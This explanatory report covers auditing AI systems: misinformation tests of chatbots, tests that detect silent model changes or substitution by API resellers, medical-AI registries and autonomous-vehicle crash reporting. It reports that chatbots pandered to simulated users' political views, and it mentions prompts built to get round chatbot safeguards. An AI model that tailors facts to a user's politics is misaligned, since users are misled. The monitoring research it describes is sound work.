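NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots since 2024. It takes false claims spreading online and asks about each in three ways. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), one prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Because the combined score covers all three kinds of prompt, a chatbot that repeats false claims only when someone deliberately manipulates it could score the same as one that sometimes misleads people who ask innocent questions.

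The 28% in the table is the latest quarterly figure that Jordaan gives. In a separate test with NewsGuard researchers in August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR asked 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that some search engines' AI summaries deserved more caution. Both results can be right because the tests used different questions.

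It is hard to find one common failure in the three audits. Factiverse's results support the idea that subtle prompts work better than blunt ones. In the extremism study, however, the risk scores changed little as the user's aims became more extreme, and NewsGuard's overall rate combines results from its gentle and hostile prompts.

### Test accounts that imitate users

A chatbot may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was mainly aimed at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was mainly aimed at the European Union. The EBU presents this as different facts for different users, but the user's location may not have caused the difference, because the answers came from different assistants and each prompt named a different broadcaster.

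Testers can isolate the effect of a user's apparent politics on an assistant's answers by changing only the user. For *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had a language model play users with different political views and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users revealed their views only indirectly. The paper reports that both chatbots adapted their answers to these views. An audit that uses only blank accounts would miss this.

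Location and language are easier to imitate. In an earlier test of how chatbots report headlines, the Reuters Institute translated its prompts and used a VPN to make its connection appear to come from another country. For the three companion apps, Dukić and colleagues also had to create the companion, which they made loyal, "judgement-free" and "edgy". Those traits may have encouraged the apps' agreeable answers, so the results apply to companions set up that way.

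Simulated users may give stronger political cues than real people do, they usually lack months of saved conversations, and some models may recognise the test. Donated conversations can help testers check how real users phrase their questions and how long they talk.

### Keeping or changing the questions

Organisations that repeat a test have to decide whether to reuse the questions. Reusing them makes rounds easier to compare, because the same hard questions appear in each. But questions about the news become outdated quickly. All four assistants struggled with the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake when sources still gave conflicting figures. If they answered correctly a year later, it might be because the sources had come to agree. Companies may also tune their products to known questions, and published answers can end up in a model's training data.

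NewsGuard uses new claims in each round, which keeps its test close to what people are currently seeing but makes its results vary sharply between rounds. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to answer 25% of the time that month, down from 40% in June. The chatbots could have improved that much in a month, but the July claims may have been easier.

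A trend can shrink or reverse depending on the months and measure chosen. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares August 2024, when chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time, with August 2025, when they did so 35% of the time. In July 2025 the figure was only 20%, so a comparison ending one month earlier would have shown almost no change. Over the full year, the share of questions that chatbots failed to answer fell from 31% to zero, and they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. NewsGuard's monthly fail rate, which counts both false claims and failures to answer, therefore fell from 49% to 35%.

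Old rounds are also hard to check. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers, because companies update their systems and new articles debunk the claims. Location, subscription and earlier chats can also change the result. To verify a score, an outsider therefore needs the questions and the original answers, with the answers' dates, links and account settings.

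A network could keep half of its questions and replace the other half each round. Suppose the error rate on the old questions falls from 45% to 30%, while the error rate on the new ones is 45%. Either the old questions have become easier, companies have tuned their products to them, or the new set is harder. Raters could help rule out the last explanation by judging the difficulty of both sets before seeing any answers. They could also re-rate some answers from the previous round without knowing their date, which would show whether the raters had become stricter. These steps would add to work that already takes journalists hours per answer, so they suit a test run once or twice a year better than a daily check for changes in a model.

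## Automated tests for unannounced changes of model

An AI company can change a model overnight, and journalists who need hours to check one answer won't notice until their next round of testing. Automated tests can look for such changes every hour. They check whether a service still behaves as it did before, or as a trusted copy of the model does, but they don't judge whether the answers are good. Most work through an API and test one endpoint at a time, meaning one model as served by one provider.

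### Why users may not know which model answers

A program that calls an API specifies a model by name but usually can't check that the response came from that model. The provider may have updated the model without changing its name, or switched to a compressed version, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits and costs less to run. The provider may also send some requests to a smaller model when demand is high.

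New instructions can change a system's behaviour even if the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. The official explanation was rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

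Resellers can also switch models without telling customers. Gateways give customers one account for many companies' models, and "shadow APIs" sell access in countries that the official company doesn't serve. A reseller that charges for an expensive model and answers with a cheap one keeps the difference. It can do this for every request or only for some, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls the partial version dilution.

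### Testing whether two endpoints match

Let $P$ be the distribution of responses from one endpoint and $Q$ the distribution from another, which may be the same endpoint a month earlier. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that they are equal:

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \text{ for every prompt } x$$

Here $y$ is a response. The auditor collects responses from both endpoints and rejects $H_0$ if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers call this model equality testing, after a 2025 paper by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin. Their own test, MET, compares responses position by position and checks whether those from different endpoints differ more than those from the same one. Nobody can try every prompt, so a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the endpoints are equal.

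The auditor can't just send the same question twice and compare the answers, because language models are random by design. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one.

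Even then, APIs can give different answers to identical requests, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The differences come from rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together, and that the size of the batch affects this order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds down both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

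The software that runs a model also affects its behaviour. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same small reasoning model on six programs, with the same hardware and settings. Its score on a set of maths problems ranged from 62% to 78%. Across the models they tested, some of the variation came from the programs' differing defaults and some from rounding. A provider could therefore change an endpoint's behaviour considerably by switching software, without changing the model.

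### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest next tokens. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability of about −0.69. An ordinary answer reveals only which token the software drew, whereas log probabilities also reveal how close the others came. Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" as the prompt, and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Depending on the provider, these cover the top 5 to 20 tokens.
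2. Repeat this until there are $N$ responses from each of the two periods or endpoints.
3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set of responses, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

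Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$.

5. Pool the $2N$ responses, split them at random into two new groups of $N$, and calculate $S$ again. After $B$ such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a difference at least as large as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \geq S\}$$

If the endpoint hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should often produce a difference as large as the observed one.

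In an invented case with two tokens, an auditor collects four responses before a suspected change and four after it.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| After | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.00, −0.98, −1.02, −1.00 |
| Average | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for token A and 0.20 for token B, so $S$ is 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four, few enough to try them all. Only the real division and its mirror image give an $S$ as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. At the usual 5% threshold, the auditor concludes that the endpoint has changed. If the later averages had been −0.51 and −1.19, with the same scatter, $S$ would be 0.01. Of the 70 divisions, 38 would give an $S$ at least that large, for a p-value of 0.54.

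#### Accuracy and cost in the benchmark

To see how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They trained some versions a little further, deleted some of the parameters in others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

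| Method | Area under the curve | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It was also much better at detecting some tiny changes. It reliably detected when about 0.1% of a model's parameters were missing, whereas the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were missing, and MET only when about half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of light retraining that alters the model very little.

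The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's price. Collecting enough responses for a comparison therefore takes several hours, so a monitor on that budget would detect a change with some delay.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers. Over more than four months they collected 1.7 million responses. Each hour, their software compared the latest 24 responses from an endpoint with the 24 before them. It flagged a change if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

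The software flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year, though the software did not monitor every endpoint for the whole period. All but three affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A customer might expect these models to stay the same, since the published files don't change. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes.

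Nobody has confirmed the 37 suspected changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers had written to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Its reply makes real changes plausible, but doesn't show which alarms were correct or whether any customer would have noticed. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text.

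The method also depends on providers choosing to return log probabilities and accept one-token requests. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked one-token requests there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

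### Tests that need only text

Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. Their software looks for prompts to which a model at temperature 0 returns either of two tokens when the request is repeated. After a slight change, the model usually returns the same token every time. If the software sends five such prompts three times each, and both tokens are equally likely for each prompt, an unchanged model would give three matching answers on all five prompts only about once in a thousand rounds.

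On a similar set of altered models, this method reached an area under the curve of 0.90 with 15 requests every hour, at a total cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 for $67. The software found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a field trial, it checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. This match is better evidence than the earlier study had, but it also shows that a change can surprise customers even when the provider has announced it.

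#### Comparing an API with a local copy

Tests for changes cannot catch a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. To detect this, the auditor must compare the provider's model with a trustworthy reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a copy of the model running on the auditor's own computer.

One test uses 100 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model the API is supposed to serve. The local model then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. If the API serves the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 local ones, so about 10 of its 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the most unexpected tenth, the API is probably serving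 something else. Because the prompts look like ordinary traffic, a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test and send it to the real model.

The researchers simulated providers that used a compressed version of a model for anywhere from none to all of their answers. On average over that range, the test caught heavily compressed (4-bit) versions of three models between 39% and 64% of the time. It caught 8-bit versions of two of the models only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Missing them may not matter much to users, since a version that no test can distinguish from the original probably answers most questions the same way.

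On live services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two providers in over 95% of trials. MET flagged a Mistral model at a third provider in every trial, but only because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. The rank-based test, which is less sensitive to formatting, flagged it in 19% of trials.

#### Allowing for honest differences

Providers differ in many harmless ways, such as a missing space. They also choose their own temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties, and a strict equality test can wrongly flag any of these as a different model. In *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such settings from partial substitution.

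They too use a local copy of the advertised model. For each answer, it calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising the model finds the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is how surprising it would expect a token there to be, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. An answer typical of the model scores near 0. A different setting tends to shift all the answers together, so the software finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shift. Answers from a substitute model remain as outliers. The software counts those that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce. The researchers set that limit by running the model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one of their four test conditions, it was seven answers out of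 200.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, and below 1% on most of them. Detection was measured by mixing in real answers from substitute models. With 200 requests, about 20 of which went to the substitute, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test condition.

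The test caught no cases in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, and the answers were long. Even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers, the test caught only 7% of cases. This is a serious gap, because an older release is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money without being noticed.

The false-alarm figures also leave out 10 endpoints with unusual features, such as very heavy compression. One of these openly adds its own instructions to every request. It triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a setting that the provider has disclosed can cause an alarm.

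When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the rank-based test and MET to tolerate the same range of settings, neither detected any 10% substitution with short answers. The researchers had to adapt both methods, which compete with their own, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the result shows how much harder it can be for an auditor to detect substitutions when a test allows for legitimate variation in settings.

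#### Choice questions for resellers

Auditors can't run closed models such as Claude and GPT on their own computers, but they can use the official API as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test of five simple questions that ask the model to pick from options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models' choices follow stable patterns. For example, one model may pick 7 in most of its answers, while another picks 4 most often.

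The auditor puts each of five questions to the official API 1,000 times and stores the results, then asks the reseller each question 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of answer counts for each question, and a formula combines the five p-values so that one very unusual result isn't lost among four ordinary ones.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, with one model in each pair posing as the other. For the four models they studied in detail, the test made the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-off cost of up to $0.96 for the reference answers.

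This was a controlled trial, so it doesn't show how many resellers cheat. Harmless instructions or slight changes in temperature again caused false alarms, often for three of the four models and sometimes for Claude. Partial substitution was tested only in simulations. A reseller could also learn to recognise the test's five fixed questions and send them to the real model.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost | Detection |
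|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Area under the curve 0.915 for small changes |
| Wavering prompts | Prompts on which the model is undecided | $2.20 a year for a test every hour | Area under the curve 0.90 for small changes |
| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per audit | 39–64% on average for 4-bit versions |
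| API-TAIL | A local copy and a list of honest settings | Up to $0.16 and 8 minutes of a graphics processor per audit | At least 69% for 10% substitution in 13 of 16 combinations |
| Choice questions | A trusted official endpoint | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct for full replacement, on four models |

The detection figures in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tests. It would make sense for a monitoring network to combine the tests, using a cheap one every hour to decide when to run an expensive one. Only the expensive test would need local copies of the model or official endpoints.

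### False alarms from repeated testing

A 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable for a single audit but not for hourly monitoring. At that rate, a network that tests 200 endpoints every hour would run about 1.75 million tests a year and get about 17,500 false alarms. If endpoints change as often as the log-probability study suggests, there would be about 170 real changes over the same year, or one for every hundred false alarms.

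The standard correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 5%, each test would need a p-value below about 0.00000003. A permutation test with ten responses on each side cannot produce a p-value that low. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 responses into two groups of ten, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

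The 12-standard-deviation rule is a rough alternative, and its false-alarm rate is unknown. Chance would almost never push $S$ that far if $S$ followed a bell curve, but nobody has shown that it does. Each hourly comparison also shares 47 of its 48 responses with the one before, which makes the recent average and spread less reliable than they would be with 100 separate measurements. The rule also requires $S$ to exceed 1, which means that the probability of a typical token has to change by a factor of about 2.7. This screens out harmless fluctuations, but it probably also hides many of the small changes that the method detected in the benchmark.

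Another remedy is to wait and see whether a change lasts. In their study of wavering prompts, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if an endpoint had behaved one way for at least four days and then another way for at least four more. This rules out brief disturbances, but it also misses a bad update that the provider reverses within a day or two.

A network can also follow each alarm with a second test on fresh responses. If that test also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, the 17,500 false alarms fall to about 175. An overloaded server could cause false alarms in both tests, so it is better for another observer to run the second one from a different account on a different day.

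### What audits of resellers have found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the addresses of 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 research papers, so a substituted model could distort scientific results as well as cheat customers. They tested eight models on each of three services. Their software sent diagnostic questions to each endpoint and identified the most similar model in its library. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. On two of the services, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4 9B, a small open model.

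Some of the mismatches don't look like fraud. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution, so the software may have confused closely related models. When the researchers tested it on six endpoints of their own, it wrongly failed those running the advertised model 3% of the time and wrongly passed substitutes 5% of the time. They stress that a match is evidence of which model is running but not proof, and that it doesn't show the seller's intent.

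Passing the test also did not guarantee quality. The software recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through these services, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested 10 commercial gateways with 55 questions, each asked five times. Their software recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from the official API. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. Added instructions or shortened answers could also keep the software from recognising GPT-5, so the gateway with the 13% figure did not necessarily use another model for the other 87% of answers.

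Lin and colleagues also checked the gateways' bills for GPT-4o. Eight matched the published prices, but one was 8% too high and another 63%. Such overcharges are easier to prove than a model substitution, because a customer can recalculate the bill from the price list and the reported usage. The researchers published their code but not the gateways' names, so outsiders can reuse the method but can't check the findings about a particular company.

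### Harm, causes and consumer apps

These tests detect changes in the model but don't measure harm. If the letter "x" sets off an alarm on the model behind the pharmacy chatbot, the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen may have become worse, better or no different. The consumer group would have to ask its medical questions again to find out. The advice can also become dangerous without any alarm, for example if the pharmacy adds an outdated leaflet to its document store, because the model behind the chatbot stays the same.

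An alarm doesn't identify its cause. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from a new type of graphics processor. Even strong evidence that a reseller served a different model doesn't show whether the reseller chose it or was deceived by a supplier. Answering such questions requires the provider's records or proof from the provider, such as hardware attestation of the software that ran.

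Most people use AI through consumer apps, which these tests barely cover because an API test misses whatever the app adds to the model. Grok's altered instructions reached people through X, so an hourly test of xAI's API could have missed all three incidents. Volunteers could type the five choice questions into an app, but they can't set the temperature or see log probabilities, and their accounts may already differ from one another. They would therefore need to collect a separate baseline for each account before the change happens.

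## Registries of outcomes in medicine and driving

Tests for model changes don't measure harm, but monitors can sometimes measure it in medicine and driving, because hospitals record patients' eventual diagnoses and police record crashes. An outcome registry is an ongoing collection of comparable results from many sites that use a technology. Monitors can use a registry to compare what an AI system predicted or did with what happened next. If someone also counts how often people used the system, monitors can calculate how often an outcome occurred per use.

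### How a radiology registry works

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for US radiologists, opened a registry called Assess-AI in November 2024. It covers software that analyses medical images, such as tools for detecting brain bleeds on head scans. At the launch, ACR described it as the world's first quality registry for AI. A tool that did well in its developer's study may do worse with another hospital's scanners or patients, and a hospital can't tell from its own results alone whether they are unusual.

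Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe how the registry works. All three have roles at the ACR.

1. The hospital sends the registry the AI tool's output, the radiologist's written report and details of the scan, such as the type of scanner. Software first removes anything that identifies the patient.
2. The registry converts the outputs of different companies' tools to a common format.
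3. A language model reads each report and extracts the radiologist's conclusion, which serves as the reference diagnosis.
4. The registry calculates how often the tool and the radiologist agreed. Each hospital sees its own figures over time next to those of other hospitals.
5. Hospital staff look into the disagreements. The key that links a record to a patient stays at the hospital, so its reviewers can open the scan, the report and the AI output together.

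The feedback can help locate a fault. If agreement drops, the hospital can sort its results by scanner software and may find that the drop began with an upgrade.

Thousands of imaging facilities send data to the ACR's other registries and can largely reuse that setup for Assess-AI. But Coombs and colleagues don't say how many have joined, and they report no pooled results for any tool. They describe dashboards for participating hospitals but no dataset that outsiders could check. The hospitals that join may also be unusually careful, since contributing to the registry is one of the criteria for an ACR badge in responsible AI use. According to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the ACR has since published the registry's technical framework and approved its first formal guidance on imaging AI.

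The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry group, planned a registry covering more kinds of medical AI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that hospitals would publish results on agreed measures alongside each product's "model card", a standard description of its training data and intended use. CHAI was still building the registry and deciding how to add these results, and eleven health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, were choosing the measures. A vendor could earn CHAI's approval by filling in the card correctly, without showing that the product worked.

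#### Agreement can mislead

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 heads, and its radiologists find bleeding in 50 of them. A tool that finds 40 of the 50 and raises 30 false alarms agrees with the radiologists 96% of the time. A broken tool that never raises an alarm agrees 95% of the time. Hospitals therefore need to count missed bleeds and false alarms separately.

Comparisons between hospitals have a similar problem. In the example, 40 of the tool's 70 alarms (57%) are correct. At a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients have bleeding, the same tool would find 8 of them and raise about 31 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct. The clinic might blame the tool, even though the share is lower because fewer of its patients have bleeding.

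The reference diagnosis can also be wrong. If the language model misread 2% of the 1,000 reports, the number of apparent disagreements would rise from 40 to about 58. Reviewers would catch most of these mistakes because they look at disagreements, but they would not see a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed, which counts as agreement. Shared mistakes are more likely if the radiologist sees the tool's answer before writing the report. A hospital could look for shared mistakes by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of the scans on which the tool and the first radiologist agreed.

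### Epic's sepsis model

Many US hospitals adopted an AI sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The tool gives each inpatient a risk score and updates it during the stay.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test by people other than its developer. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%, at an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts were false. Its area under the curve, where 0.5 is random guessing, was 0.63, below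 the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from how researchers scored the model. A patient-level test might take each patient's highest score, so one high score in a ten-day stay counts as a correct warning if the patient later develops sepsis. A prediction-level test judges every score separately, so it would count any low scores just before the sepsis began as failures.

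Researchers also disagree about who had sepsis, because no single test settles the diagnosis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines how much the choice of definition matters for the second version of Epic's model, released in November 2022. That version's inputs include the patient's medications, so if a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for a suspected infection, a high score may only reflect the doctor's judgement.

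A registry can record an effective sepsis alert as a false alarm. If a nurse responds to the alert and early antibiotics stop the infection, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis. One remedy is to run the model for a few weeks without showing its scores to staff, then compare the scores with what happens to the patients.

The second version seems better at ranking patients by risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. The model still produced many false alerts, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. Epic trains this version on each hospital's own records, so the study in effect tested several models. Other hospitals can't assume that their copies will do as well, and the study recommends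 that every hospital run its own test.

The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic tools, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. In those tests, the tools performed worse and less consistently than Epic had reported.

### Reports about AI medical devices

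The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database called MAUDE, to which manufacturers, hospitals and others report deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* analysed the 943 reports about AI devices in its sample and found large gaps in the four important fields it checked. It treated fields as missing if they were blank or marked "No information", but counted "Not applicable" as an answer, so some of the completed fields may have contained nothing useful to investigators.

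The reports also come from a small share of products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers all the AI devices that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Only 5.2% had a reported adverse event, and the FDA or the manufacturer had recalled 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other devices that went through the same approval process.

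AI devices may be safer, but their failures are also harder to recognise. Hospital staff will notice that an infusion pump has stopped, but a tumour that an image-reading tool missed may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. MAUDE also lacks exposure data, so nobody can turn its counts into harm rates.

### The US crash-reporting order

Crashes of driverless cars are much harder to overlook. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes under a standing general order. The latest version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named, currently 106, and does not cover private drivers.

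The order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but requires a human to watch the road at all times, and automated driving systems, which can handle all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

| Technology | Report within five days of learning of the crash | Report by the 15th of the next month |
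|---|---|---|
| Level 2 assistance | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Nothing further |
| Automated driving | Any of the above, or a vehicle towed away | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A company must report even an alleged crash that it has not verified, and a media story counts as notice. A crash can also be reportable if the car contributed to it without touching anything. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

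NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 changes, which took effect that June, extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and added the damage threshold. Companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company needs to report each crash. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA explains that the one-day deadline gave it little benefit because its own follow-up often started several days after a report. The damage threshold also means that crash counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, since a fall in reported minor crashes could come entirely from the new rule.

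#### What the public can't see

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number. The public can see that a crash occurred and how serious it was, but may not be able to tell what caused it.

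*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the public version of its reports. NHTSA receives the full text and can investigate, but an outside researcher can't tell whether the two cars stopped because of the same fault.

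The Level 2 data also depend on how each manufacturer learns of crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company whose cars send this data can therefore report more crashes than a competitor with the same crash rate.

The order also does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere.

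### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, used those figures in a study covering 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports the study, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives further details.

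The raw reports were unsuitable for a direct comparison. The older rules required a crash report even when a car scraped its underside entering a car park, which people rarely call the police about. Teoh and colleagues removed hundreds of redundant records, then excluded about a quarter of the remaining incidents because they happened off public roads, involved a human driving or were not really crashes. That left 736 crashes involving several companies.

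They then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. An airbag deployment was enough for a crash to qualify, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. About 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, including 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of them in cars operating without a human driver.

The human baseline came from police-reported crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin over the same years. People drove about 222 billion miles there, compared with about 50 million for driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

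#### A rate and its confidence interval

Using the rounded mileage, Waymo's rate was

$$\frac{64 \text{ crashes}}{50 \text{ million miles}} = 1.28 \text{ per million miles}$$

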